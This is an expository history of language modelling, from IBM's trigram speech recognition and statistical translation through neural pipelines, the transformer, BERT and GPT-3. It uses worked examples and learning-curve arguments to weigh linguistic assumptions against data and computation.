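The first factor comes from the acoustic model, which estimates how likely these words are to produce this sound. The second comes from the language model. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a recogniser must choose between "I will be back soonish" and "I will be bassoon dish". Suppose the acoustic model scores "bassoon dish" slightly higher, at 0.003 against 0.002, but the language model gives "back soonish" a probability of one in a billion and "bassoon dish" one in a trillion. The products are 2 × 10^-12 for "back soonish" and 3 × 10^-15 for "bassoon dish", so the recogniser chooses "back soonish".

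The formula also lets researchers train the two models on different data. The acoustic model needs recordings with transcripts, while the language model needs only text, which is much easier to collect.

At first the group avoided estimating P(W) by using an artificial grammar that generated sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol". Because a computer had produced the sentences, the group knew their exact probabilities. It introduced the term "perplexity" to measure how hard such a task was. IBM's grammar had a perplexity of about 7, and Jelinek gives a figure of 2 for the grammar in ARPA's project.

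In about 1978 the group turned to real sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Speakers had to pause between words, and the system learned each speaker's voice separately. Everyone assumed that the language model should have something to do with English grammar. Stan Petrick, one of the linguists, had promised to "just make a little grammar", but he never did. At the suggestion of John Cocke, a computer scientist at IBM, the group used trigrams instead:

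P(w1, w2, …, wk) ≈ P(w1, w2) × P(w3 | w1, w2) × … × P(wk | wk−2, wk−1)

A plain count gives a probability of zero to every trigram missing from the training text, and a recogniser that uses such counts can never output these trigrams, however clearly someone says them. The group's solution was to mix the trigram frequency with the bigram frequency and the frequency of the single word:

P(w3 | w1, w2) = λ3 × f(w3 | w1, w2) + λ2 × f(w3 | w2) + λ1 × f(w3)

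The weights λ3, λ2 and λ1 sum to 1. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that a corpus of a million words contains "ship the" 20 times and "the" 50,000 times. "Ship the order" occurs five times, "the order" 500 times and "order" 1,000 times. "Ship the piano" never occurs, but "the piano" occurs 50 times and "piano" 100 times.

- "order" after "ship the": 0.6 × 5/20 + 0.3 × 500/50,000 + 0.1 × 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.1531
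- "piano" after "ship the": 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 50/50,000 + 0.1 × 100/1,000,000 = 0.00031

"Piano" now has a low probability instead of zero. Engineers have to choose the weights using text left out of the counts, because the trigram frequencies would always fit the counted text best and λ3 would come out as 1.

The group reached its target of near real-time recognition by 1984. Linguists and artificial intelligence researchers had good reasons to doubt that the approach would get this far. Reddy and Baker recall in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, written with a colleague, that linguists knew no machine with a fixed number of states could describe a human language. They answer that a hidden Markov model can approximate a language without being a theory of it, as long as the designer gives the hidden states whatever information about the past matters for the future. The designer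 still has to decide what matters, so some linguistic assumptions remain, though far fewer than in Hearsay-II.

### IBM's attempts to bring grammar back

The IBM group chose trigrams, but Jelinek writes that its members were unhappy with the "crude" n-gram model and "sure" that a suitable grammatical approach would be better. Mark Liberman, a linguist who knew him, writes in Language Log's *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics* (2010) that Jelinek's favourite adjective for n-gram models was "moronic". Liberman thinks Jelinek meant this as a challenge to do better, and believed it was hard to show an improvement.

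The group first tried giving the language model the parts of speech of the preceding words, such as noun or verb. This did not help, although the program that Lalit Bahl and Robert Mercer wrote to label parts of speech became widely useful for other purposes. The group also used decision trees, which sort word histories into classes through a series of questions about the context. These improved the model, but Jelinek thought the gain did not justify the extra complexity, particularly once the internet supplied enormous amounts of text. This is close to what Sutton would predict, since refining the model was worth less when data became plentiful.

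The most ambitious attempt was a treebank, or collection of parsed sentences. In 1987 IBM commissioned one from the University of Lancaster in England, where researchers had already made a smaller one by hand. Jelinek wanted quantity more than quality because he planned to extract the grammar statistically. He preferred intelligent native speakers to linguists as annotators and expected their mistakes to cancel out. IBM then worked with the University of Pennsylvania on statistical parsers. Jelinek also persuaded DARPA to support a shared repository for such data, which became the Linguistic Data Consortium at Pennsylvania.

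The people who had replaced grammar with counting spent years trying to put grammar back in a way that suited computation. They supplied human knowledge as examples, as in the first AlphaGo. Jelinek does not report that a parser-based language model ever replaced the trigram model in IBM's recogniser. In 2009 he judged that the statistical approach was dominant and that linguists' knowledge "is added wherever it fits".

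This history complicates Jelinek's most famous remark. One Language Log reader remembered it as saying that the speech recogniser's performance went up every time he fired a linguist. Another version is "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves". *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics* (Cox, 2010) traces the remark to a 1988 paper by Jelinek about evaluating grammars, though Cox was unsure whether Jelinek ever published the paper. A comment on the blog post *very sad news* (2010) points to a 1996 article in which Jelinek discusses the remark's origin.

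Jelinek acknowledged the remark but qualified it. He titled a 2004 prize lecture, published the next year, *Some of my Best Friends are Linguists*, partly to correct the impression that he disliked them. His 2009 account mentions no firings. The three linguists returned to their original department at about the time the group started work on natural speech. The remark was a joke about one laboratory, and the record of the treebank is better evidence of what Jelinek thought about grammar.

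### From speech to translation

In 1987 the IBM group applied the same formula to translation. To translate a French sentence, F, the program pretends that the writer was thinking in English and that the English sentence, E, came out in French. It then looks for the E that maximises

P(F | E) × P(E)

The language model, P(E), again needs only English text. For the translation model, P(F | E), the group used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. An anonymous reviewer for Coling 1988, a leading conference on language processing, wanted to reject the first results, writing that researchers had recognised the statistical approach as mistaken by 1950 and that "The crude force of computers is not science".

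The parliamentary record shows which sentences correspond, but not which words. The group developed five translation models of increasing complexity. The simplest, Model 1, ignores word order and assumes that each French word comes from one English word. It can learn a dictionary from sentence pairs alone. For example, the program might be given two pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". At first it treats every link within a pair as equally likely. "La" appears with "the" in both pairs, so when the program adds up the links, the probability that "the" produces "la" becomes 1/2, against 1/4 each for "maison" and "fleur". In the next round "maison" is twice as likely to come from "house" as from "the", because "house" now produces it with probability 1/2 and "the" with probability 1/4. The probability of "la" given "the" rises to 0.6, and that of "maison" given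 "house" rises from 0.5 to 0.57. With more rounds, both get close to 1.

The later models added word positions, the number of French words that each English word tends to produce, and a more careful treatment of word order. None of them used a grammar of English or French. Their main linguistic assumption was that translation works more or less word by word, which is often false.

Phrase-based systems, which became the standard approach in the early 2000s, relaxed this assumption by translating short sequences of words as units. German "es gibt", literally "it gives", becomes "there is" in one step. These sequences did not have to be phrases in the linguist's sense, and "there is" is not a complete unit in a parse tree. In 2003 Philipp Koehn, Franz Och and Daniel Marcu tested fairly directly whether they should be, by restricting a system to sequences that did form such units. The translations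 got worse because the restriction removed too many useful pairs.

Phrase-based systems had trouble when words had to move a long way, as they often must between Chinese and English. In 2005 David Chiang introduced phrases with gaps that other phrases could fill. For example, French "ne … pas" around a verb corresponds to English "do not" before it. The result was formally a grammar, but the program learned it from translated text without parse trees, and it beat a leading phrase-based system at translating Chinese. Other researchers used statistical parsers to label the English side of their data, which also helped most between languages with very different word order. Syntax thus partly returned to translation, mainly in a form that systems could learn from data.

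### Church's pendulum

Kenneth Church (2007), who had worked on statistical methods at AT&T Bell Laboratories, describes the change in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*. He contrasts empiricism, the study of language through data, with rationalism, the approach of Noam Chomsky and others who emphasised the underlying rules. He says that the statistical researchers of the 1990s only wanted "a seat at the table". Funding was scarce, text was suddenly plentiful, and they thought it better to do simple things well than to keep failing at hard ones. He complains that their success left little room for anything else.

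An analysis of 16,500 papers, which Church cites, traces the start of the shift to two papers from 1988, the year of the hostile review. One was by Church and the other by the IBM translation group. In the obituary *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman argues that Jelinek's greatest influence came from the practice of testing competing algorithms against one another. This practice favoured methods whose output people could score, including trigram models.

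Church thought that the new generation had forgotten the strongest objections. Chomsky had pointed out in the 1950s that English sentences can contain other sentences, as in "The man who said that S, is arriving today", where S stands for any sentence, including another of the same kind, and so on without limit. With enough nesting, a system with a fixed number of states can no longer match each subject to its verb. The argument applies to hidden Markov models as well as n-grams. Church accepted it but reported that, in his generation's experience, attempts to handle rare long-distance dependencies usually broke more sentences than they fixed.

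Church predicted that the field might return to rationalism in the 2010s, since empiricism had dominated the 1950s, rationalism the 1970s and empiricism again the 1990s. He admits that he drew this pattern to make a point and did not fit it to data, and three periods would be a weak basis for a forecast. His better reason was that short n-grams could capture only the easy facts about language, so once researchers had used those up, their successors would have to deal with the harder ones. They did so in the 2010s, but with neural networks that learned from even more text.

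## Neural networks replace the linguistic pipeline, 2011 to 2020

Church expected the next generation to rebel against his own. It did, but Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, report that it revived neural networks rather than rules. They contrast the older practice, in which engineers design intermediate representations such as parts of speech and parse trees, with end-to-end learning, in which the system learns whatever lies between the raw input and the final answer. Between 2011 and 2020, end-to-end learning took over one language task after another.

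### The pipeline on one sentence

Around 2010, a typical system for analysing text was a chain of programs, each working on the output of the one before. Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, describe the chain for semantic role labelling, the task of working out who did what to whom. One of their example sentences is "The luxury auto maker last year sold 1,214 cars in the U.S." A pipeline would handle it roughly like this:

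1. A program splits the text into 12 words, keeping "1,214" and "U.S." whole despite their punctuation.
2. A tagger gives each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, so that "sold" becomes a past-tense verb.
3. A parser builds a tree in which "the luxury auto maker" and "last year" are phrases and "in the U.S." belongs with "sold".
4. Another program computes features of each phrase in the tree.
5. A statistical classifier uses the features to label the maker as the seller, the cars as the thing sold, "last year" as the time and "in the U.S." as the place.

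The features in the fourth step contained much of the linguistics. Standard ones included the type of phrase, its main word, whether it came before or after the verb, the path through the tree from the phrase to the verb, and whether the sentence was active or passive. The example shows why designers needed several. "Last year" is a noun phrase before the verb and is closer to it than the real subject is, so a classifier using only position would probably label it as the seller. The main word, "year", is evidence against that label. In "1,214 cars were sold", the phrase before the verb is the thing sold, so the classifier also needs the feature that marks the sentence as passive.

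Researchers designed features using linguistic intuition, then trial and error, and had to start again for each task. One team added 12 types of feature to the standard list. Collobert and colleagues noticed that the best systems used more hand-designed features on harder tasks, which suggested that tasks harder than semantic role labelling would need even more.

People also labelled the training data for most steps. The tagger in the standard test learned from about 912,000 hand-tagged words of the *Wall Street Journal*, the parser from the trees of the Penn Treebank, and the classifier from about 950,000 words with roles marked by annotators.

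Errors accumulated along the pipeline. A good tagger got 97.24% of words right, but if its mistakes were independent, it would tag all 12 words of the example correctly only about 71% of the time (0.9724^12). The parser then worked from those tags. If it attached "in the U.S." to "cars" instead of "sold", the classifier would probably treat the phrase as part of the thing sold and find no location. Later programs could seldom correct an earlier mistake. To avoid relying on a single parse, the best role-labelling system used six parse trees for each sentence, from two different parsers.

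### Learning the features from raw text

Collobert and colleagues replaced the hand-designed features with a neural network. It gave each of 100,000 words a vector, a list of 50 initially random numbers. To label a word, the network passed the vectors of that word and its neighbours through several layers to produce a score for each possible label. For role labelling, it used the vectors of the whole sentence. Training adjusted the layers and the vectors together. They used almost the same design for role labelling and three simpler tasks: part-of-speech tagging, chunking (marking short phrases) and named entity recognition (finding names of people, places and organisations).

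Trained only on the annotated data, the network did worse than conventional systems on all four tasks. Most words appeared too rarely in this data for the network to learn sensible vectors for them. In the role-labelling network, the words whose vectors were closest to that of "France" included "persuade" and "Blackstock".

The remedy was more text, without annotation. Collobert and colleagues trained a language model for seven weeks on 852 million words from Wikipedia and the Reuters news agency. It learned to give a real stretch of text a higher score than the same stretch with its middle word replaced by another. For each such pair, training reduced

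max(0, 1 − score of real text + score of altered text)

Suppose "the cat sat on the" scores 3 and "the cat pizza on the" scores 2.8. The error is 1 − 3 + 2.8 = 0.8, so training pushes the two scores apart. If the altered text scored 1.5, the sum would be −0.5, so the error would be 0 and nothing would change. After this training, the words with vectors nearest to that of "France" included Austria, Belgium and Germany. The network for each task then started from these vectors instead of random ones.

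The table gives the results. Tagging scores are the percentage of words labelled correctly. The others are F1 scores, which combine precision P, the share of the system's labels that are right, with recall R, the share of the true labels that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A system with 80% precision and 70% recall has an F1 of about 74.7%.

| Task | Conventional benchmark | Network, annotated data only | Network with vectors from raw text | With hand-designed inputs as well |
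|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 97.24 | 96.37 | 97.20 | 97.29 |
| Chunking | 94.29 | 90.33 | 93.63 | 94.32 |
| Named entities | 89.31 | 81.47 | 88.67 | 89.59 |
| Role labelling | 77.92 | 70.99 | 74.15 | 76.06 |

The middle two columns differ only in the use of raw text, which raised the named-entity score by more than seven points. The hand-designed inputs in the last column were word endings for tagging, part-of-speech tags for chunking, a list of 8,000 names for named entities and a parse tree for role labelling. They added less than a point to the scores on the first three tasks and almost two points on role labelling. Role labelling was also the only task where the network still scored below the benchmark system, which used six parse trees to the network's one. When both used the same single tree, on a separate set of test sentences, the network scored 75.42 and the benchmark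 system 74.76. Syntax therefore still helped in 2011, but a network could use it with much less engineering.

Collobert and colleagues explained their success much as Sutton would eight years later. The computation their training method needed grew only in proportion to the number of examples, so the method could benefit from faster computers. They wrote that if they had started training the language model ten years earlier, on a computer of that time, "training would only be nearing completion today".

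In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, which learned word vectors with much less computation than earlier methods by training a very simple network to predict a word's neighbours. *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics* (Opitz, Wein and Schneider, 2025) lists word vectors as a milestone of the neural era. The vectors removed the assumption that a vocabulary is a list of unrelated items. Seeing "ship the piano" doesn't help a trigram model predict "ship the organ", but a network whose vectors for "piano" and "organ" are similar will treat the two alike. Because word vectors were used as components of other systems, no single before-and-after score measures their effect.

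### Translation with two networks

The phrase-based translation systems of the 2000s had separate models for phrases and for fluent output, along with rules for combining and reordering the pieces. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, replaced all of this with two LSTMs, the networks that read one word at a time. The first read an English sentence and turned it into a vector, v, of 8,000 numbers. The second wrote the French sentence, y1, y2 and so on, one word at a time:

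P(French | English) = P(y1 | v) × P(y2 | v, y1) × P(y3 | v, y1, y2) × …

The second network is a language model that also has the English sentence as context. The system received no information about which words corresponded, and its design did not assume that translation proceeds phrase by phrase.

The researchers trained on 12 million sentence pairs for about ten days on eight graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many of the short word sequences in a translation also appear in a human one. On the English-to-French test of a 2014 competition, five LSTMs working together scored 34.8, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based baseline and 37.0 for the best system in the competition. The networks could also write only the 80,000 French words in their vocabulary, so the name of an Audi board member,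 Ulrich Hackenberg, came out as "Ulrich" and a marker for an unknown word.

One of the largest gains came when Sutskever and colleagues fed in the English words in reverse order, which raised the BLEU score of a single network from 25.9 to 30.6. They thought this made training easier by putting the start of the English sentence close to the start of the French one. The gain depended on a human idea, but the idea was about training networks rather than about French.

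### A parser without a grammar

Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues (2014), in *Grammar as a Foreign Language*, applied the same method to parsing, the task that depended most on grammar. They wrote each parse tree as a string of brackets, so that the network could "translate" a sentence into its tree. "John ate the apple" becomes

(S (NP XX )NP (VP XX (NP XX XX )NP )VP )S

where S is the sentence, NP a noun phrase, VP a verb phrase and each XX a word. They had originally put part-of-speech tags in place of the XXs, and removing the tags raised the score by about a point. Conventional parsers, by contrast, benefit a lot from such tags.

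The plain pair of LSTMs scored below 70 when it learned from the usual 40,000 hand-parsed sentences. The researchers then added attention, a mechanism that Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues had recently introduced for translation. With attention, the second network no longer depends on one summary of the sentence. Before writing each symbol, it gives every input word a score, s, converts the scores to weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information about the words:

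weight of word i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + …)

If a system translating "the white house" gives the three words scores of 0, 1 and 4, the weights are about 0.02, 0.05 and 0.94, so the next French word depends mostly on "house". The network learns from examples how to score the words.

A single network with attention, trained on the same 40,000 sentences, scored 88.3, and five networks together scored 90.5. The Berkeley parser, a leading grammar-based system, scored 90.4. A single network trained on 11 million sentences, nearly all of them parsed by machine, scored 92.5. The best previous result was 92.4, from several parsers combined.

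The network's lead was narrow and did not hold everywhere. It scored 95.7 on questions, against 96.2 for Google's own version of the Berkeley parser, and the two were about level on web text. The 11 million trees came from sentences that two conventional parsers had analysed in the same way. The network's design included no assumptions about grammar, but it learned from the output of parsers that did include them, and those parsers had learned from linguists' trees.

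The large training set still supports Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge makes a method less able to use computation. A conventional parser's computation grows with the cube of the sentence length, so a sentence twice as long takes eight times as much. Vinyals and colleagues knew of no standard parser trained on hundreds of millions of words and thought it would be hard to train one efficiently. Their network processed more than 120 sentences a second on an ordinary processor.

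They also found that starting from word2vec vectors, trained on 10 billion words, added only 0.3 to 0.4 points. Word vectors had helped Collobert and colleagues far more, so the benefit depended heavily on the task and the rest of the system.

### The 2016 competition and Google Translate

An annual translation competition tested neural and older systems on the same sentences. Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016), in *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*, report 102 entries from 24 institutions. About 150 human judges ranked the translations without knowing which system had produced them, giving 569,287 comparisons between pairs of systems. "Constrained" entries could train only on data the organisers supplied, so they could not win by training on private text.

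The University of Edinburgh entered phrase-based, syntax-based and neural systems. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) report in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* that the neural entry was the best constrained system, or tied for best, in seven of the eight translation directions it attempted. The team's improvements to its basic network added between 4.3 and 11.2 BLEU points. One of them, back-translation, turned text that existed only in the target language into training data. For example, a team building an English-to-Czech system can translate Czech news into English by machine and train on the resulting pairs. This let neural systems use the plentiful one-language text that statistical systems had relied on for their language models.

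Google replaced its own phrase-based system in the same year. According to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016), neural translation had usually been less accurate than phrase-based translation, especially with very large training sets. Training was slow, rare words caused mistakes, and the networks sometimes left out part of a sentence. Even with enough data, therefore, the general method did not start winning until engineers made it work at that scale.

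Plain LSTMs trained well with four layers, barely with six and very badly with more than eight. The Google team added shortcuts between layers, which let them use eight layers to read the sentence and eight to write the translation. They broke rare words into pieces, so that "feud" became "fe" and "ud". When choosing among possible translations, the system penalised those that ignored part of the original. The researchers made no adjustments for particular languages. Training the English-to-French model took about six days on 96 GPUs.

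On the public English-to-German test, a single network scored 24.6 BLEU, compared with 20.7 for a phrase-based system. Google also asked bilingual people to rate translations from 0 to 6. For English to Spanish, Google's old system averaged 4.89, its new one 5.43 and human translators 5.50. For English to Chinese, the averages were 4.04, 4.59 and 4.99.

The 60% reduction in errors that Wu and colleagues report measures how much of the gap in ratings between the old system and human translators had closed. In Spanish this was (5.43 − 4.89) / (5.50 − 4.89), or nearly 90%, and in Chinese nearly 60%. The test used 500 isolated and fairly simple sentences for each language pair, which makes any system that translates one sentence at a time look better. Still, Google had decades of statistical translation research to draw on and far more data than the public tests provided, so its phrase-based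 system was about as strong a baseline as neural translation could have had.

### The transformer

An LSTM still contains an assumption about language, that words should be read in order, with a running summary carried forward. This also limits speed, because the summary at word 20 depends on the summary at word 19, and even thousands of processors can't compute both at once. Google wanted layers that read in both directions but used them only at the bottom of its network, because each additional one would have left most of the GPUs idle.

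In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google dropped this assumption. Their transformer has no running summary and relies on attention to move information between words. The network uses each word's current vector to compute three lists of numbers, called the word's query, key and value. To update a word, it multiplies the word's query with the key of every word to get scores, turns the scores into weights with the formula above, and averages the values using those weights. Several "heads" do this in parallel and can learn to pick out different patterns. The network can also update all the words in a sentence at the same time.

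The transformer has no built-in notion of word order, so a position signal is added to each word's vector, and the network learns how to use it. On the English-to-German test, the transformer scored 28.4, against 26.3 for eight of Google's LSTM systems combined. The largest version trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs.

The transformer fits the bitter lesson well, because removing an assumption about how people read made the method better at using parallel computers. But people still had to invent it, and they chose the design partly to suit the hardware.

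### Syntax against pretraining in 2018

Role labelling had been the exception in 2011. By 2017 several neural systems that used no syntax had overtaken the systems that did, although researchers had long assumed the task required parsing. The networks still made mistakes that a correct parse tree would have prevented, particularly with phrases like "in the U.S.".

Strubell, Verga and colleagues (2018), in *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling*, built syntax into a transformer. They trained one attention head to point from each word to its syntactic parent, so that in a sentence about seeing a sloth, "sloth" points to "saw". The other heads had no such constraint. After training, users could replace the head's predictions with trees from a better parser without retraining the network.

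A few months earlier, the Allen Institute for AI had released ELMo, which takes its word vectors from large LSTM language models trained on raw text. ELMo dropped word2vec's assumption that a word has one fixed representation. It computes a new vector for a word in each sentence, so "bank" gets different vectors for a river bank and a savings bank. Adding ELMo to one existing role-labelling system raised its F1 score on newspaper text from 82.5 to 86.0.

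Strubell and colleagues tested their system with and without both kinds of help. The "ordinary vectors" in this table are GloVe vectors, which are similar to word2vec's. The Brown corpus contains a different kind of text from the newspaper articles the system trained on.

| System | F1, newspaper text | F1, Brown corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vectors, no syntax | 83.72 | 71.51 |
| Ordinary vectors, trees from an outside parser | 84.99 | 74.66 |
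| ELMo, no syntax | 86.09 | 76.35 |
| ELMo, trees from an outside parser | 86.90 | 78.25 |

With ordinary vectors, adding trees raised the score by 1.3 points on newspaper text and 3.2 on the Brown corpus. ELMo without trees raised it by 2.4 and 4.8. The best system used both, but ELMo's vectors already contained much of what the trees provided, so with ELMo the trees added 0.8 and 1.9 points. On the development sentences of a second, harder collection of text, the trees' benefit fell from 1.0 to 0.1 with ELMo.

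Nearly half of the paper's main gain, 2.5 points over the previous best system, came from the team's better network without any syntax. With ordinary word vectors, the version that relied on its own parses did no better on newspaper text than the version with no syntax. The gain in the second row came from the outside parser, which the team had retrained using ELMo, so even this result in favour of syntax depended partly on pretraining.

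Perfect trees would have helped much more. With trees made by human annotators, the system with ELMo gained about four points on the harder collection. Knowledge of syntax was therefore still useful in principle in 2018, but accurate trees were hard to get for new sentences. The outside parser got the whole tree right for only 38% of them.

### BERT and GPT-3

BERT, which Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google released in October 2018, combined pretraining with the transformer. They trained the network on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia by hiding some of the words and having it fill them in. A short further round of training adapted the same network to each task, with hardly any new parts. On GLUE, a set of nine tests of language understanding, BERT raised the best score by 7.7 points to 80.5. Its success removed the assumption that each task needs its own architecture. Church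 and Liberman counted nearly 14,000 citations of the BERT paper within two years. Researchers soon began to test whether BERT had learned parts of speech and syntax by itself.

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, also dropped the annotated training set for each task. It was a transformer with 175 billion adjustable numbers, trained to predict the next token in some 300 billion tokens of text. To use it for a task, people wrote an instruction and perhaps a few examples, and the model continued the text. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4% when given a few examples, compared with a previous best of 68%. Specialised systems were still ahead on other tasks, such as translation from English into French, where GPT-3 scored well below the best of them.

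The 2010 pipeline needed human annotation at nearly every step, whereas GPT-3 was trained with a great deal of computation on text that people had already written for other reasons.

### Too many things changed at once

This sequence of records has a serious weakness as evidence for the bitter lesson. Data, computation, architecture and training methods all changed together, so no one can tell from the scores alone how much each contributed. GPT-3 learned from about 350 times as much text as the language model of Collobert and colleagues, but it also had a different architecture, far more computing power and nine years of improvements in training.

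Comparisons within a single paper are more useful, and they point to different sources of improvement. Collobert and colleagues gained seven points on named entities by adding raw text, with the network unchanged. Vinyals and colleagues gained at least 18 points by adding attention, with the 40,000 training sentences unchanged. Researchers invented attention to solve a problem in translation, where each word of the output depends mainly on a few words of the input. It therefore reflects human insight, though it assumes much less than a grammar does.

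Researchers also didn't scale up the older methods to the same extent. A grammar-based parser trained on 11 million sentences might have improved a good deal, or it might have been too slow to train. Researchers moved to neural networks before anyone had much reason to find out. Church and Liberman think that fashion plays a large part in such moves, and that at every stage some combination of approaches has beaten the best single approach. Strubell's 2018 results fit that view, although syntax was already contributing less.

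Within a few years, detailed linguistic design stopped being necessary for the best results in tagging, translation, parsing and role labelling, across more than one laboratory and benchmark.

### The same tasks in 2026

In 2026 a person can ask a general-purpose language model in plain English to translate the sentence about the car maker into French or to identify who sold what. The model needs no separate tagger or parser. Opitz and colleagues found no built-in assumptions about grammar in the published training procedure for Meta's Llama 3.1. They argue that linguistics still matters for evaluating systems, for annotated test data and for languages with little text.

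Some newer systems use language models to supply the annotation that the old pipeline lacked. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* has a language model resolve ambiguities, such as which word "in the U.S." modifies, and leaves the exact structure to a grammar. The model got 95% of those attachments right. When asked for a complete tree directly, it linked only 12.4% of words to the correct parent, which the paper takes as proof that grammars are still necessary. One experiment with a general-purpose model is weak evidence for that, especially since networks trained for parsing do far better. *Exploiting Pre-trained Encoder-Decoder Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituent Parsing* (2026) treats parsing as writing out a sequence, as Vinyals and colleagues did, but starts from transformers pretrained on large amounts of text.

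## Learning curves and the theory of why computation favours fewer assumptions

Between 2011 and 2020, data, computation and design all improved together, so the benchmark records cannot show which of them contributed most to the gains. A learning curve is more informative. To make one, researchers train the same method with increasing amounts of text or computation and plot its error each time. Comparing the curves of two methods shows whether the one that is ahead on a small corpus stays ahead on a large one.

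### Two curves that cross

Part of a system's error comes from wrong assumptions. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so no amount of text will teach it that the verb agrees with "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Another part comes from limited data, when the model could represent the right answer but has seen too few examples to find it. This part shrinks as the text grows. Some error remains with any method, because nobody can predict another person's next word with certainty.

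A strong assumption reduces the error from limited data because it leaves the learner fewer possibilities to choose from. If the assumption is wrong, it causes an error that more data cannot remove.

An invented example shows what follows. Let N be the amount of training text in millions of words, and measure error in arbitrary units:

grammar-based model: 0.20 + 0.80/N^(1/2)

general model: 1.60/N^(1/4)

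The 0.20 is the error from wrong assumptions, perhaps because the grammar has no analysis for some constructions that people use. The general model has no such term, but it learns more slowly. The last column of the table sets the 0.20 to zero, as if the grammar were perfect.

| Training text | Grammar-based model | General model | Grammar-based model, perfect grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million words | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
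| 256 million words | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 3.1 billion words | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 10 billion words | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.008 |

At 16 million words the grammar-based model has half the error of the other model, so a researcher who tested both at that size would reasonably conclude that grammar helps. The curves cross near 3.1 billion words. Beyond that point extra text hardly improves the grammar-based model, because nearly all its remaining error is the 0.20 that more text cannot remove.

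With a perfect grammar, however, the grammar-based model stays ahead at every size in the table, and its relative lead grows. The general model's error is four times as large at 16 million words and twenty times as large at 10 billion. So mathematics alone does not guarantee that computation favours fewer assumptions. Sutton's argument works only if the assumption is partly wrong or takes a lot of resources to use.

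Annotation is one such expense. Suppose that a model has a perfect grammar but can learn only from sentences that people have parsed by hand, and that there are a million words of these, roughly the size of the Penn Treebank. Its error is then 0.80. The general model reaches the same error with 16 million words of ordinary text, which is far easier to get. Computation can also limit the training text, because a slow parser may get through only a fraction of it in the time available. Sutton stressed that researchers' hours count too.

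### A billion words of confusable pairs

In 2001 most language researchers still compared their methods on about a million words of text. Michele Banko and Eric Brill at Microsoft wanted a better grammar checker, and they tried giving existing algorithms more text before designing new algorithms or features. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) tested this on choosing between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principal" and "principle". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so a program can hide the word, guess it and check the guess without annotators.

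They collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem. They tested on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Three of their four learners used the standard features, which were the words near the gap and short sequences of words and parts of speech. The fourth only recorded which of the confusable words had occurred most often between the same two neighbours.

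Average accuracy over ten sets of confusable words rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of text, and it was still rising at a billion words. For one learner, going from a million words to a billion cut the error on "then" and "than" from 3.8% to 1.2%, and on "among" and "between" from 18.2% to 9.8%. Banko and Brill's companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, reports that the worst learner with about 20 million words beat the best one with a million.

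The ranking of the learners also changed. The one that only remembered neighbouring words was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion, so the learning curves crossed. That learner used the least linguistic information of the four, and its assumption that only the adjacent words matter was cruder than any the others made. The experiment supports the general point that a wrong assumption does more harm as data grows, but it doesn't show that grammatical knowledge is that kind of assumption.

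Banko and Brill also examined by hand a sample of the mistakes that one learner still made after a billion words, and their categories roughly match the two parts of the error in the invented example. In 57% of cases, the sentence contained a useful clue that had never appeared in the training text, as in "It's baseball's only team-owned spring training site", so more text could fix the mistake. In 42%, the features were not enough to settle the question, and Banko and Brill thought the answer might require long-range dependencies or an understanding of meaning. The remaining 1% were errors in the newspaper text.

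Differences between learners mattered less as the corpus grew. With a small corpus, a vote among three learners was more accurate than the best single learner. Beyond a million words voting added little, and on the largest corpora it reduced accuracy, because the learners were increasingly wrong on the same cases. When one of two learners was wrong, the other was right 26% of the time at a million words but only 16% at a billion.

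Extra text helped this much only when the labels were right. Banko and Brill also trained ten classifiers on a million correctly labelled words, then had them label more text and kept the cases on which all ten agreed. Accuracy in choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million words but fell to 95.9% with 500 million, against 98.8% for a billion words with correct labels. They estimated that having people check part-of-speech tags for a billion words would take about 1.5 million hours and cost about $15 million, although they hoped that better tools could cut this a great deal. Parse trees would cost much more, while next-word prediction needs no such labels.

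### Crude counting at web scale

Google tried the same thing with translation. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 talk by Franz Och, who had helped invent phrase-based translation before moving to Google. His slide showed translation quality rising steadily as the language model's training text grew to more than a trillion words. Each doubling of the text improved quality by the same amount. One of Saphra's co-authors attended the talk and remembers established academics panicking about grant applications they had already submitted.

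In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained n-gram models on up to 2 trillion tokens, which gave them as many as 300 billion distinct n-grams. The best way of handling unseen sequences was Kneser-Ney smoothing, which lowers the counts of sequences that did occur and shares out the freed probability according to how many different contexts each word appears in. Collecting those statistics across many machines is slow, so Brants and colleagues proposed a much cruder method called Stupid Backoff. If a sequence is in the table, the method uses its relative frequency. Otherwise, it drops the first word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies by a fixed penalty, which they set to 0.4.

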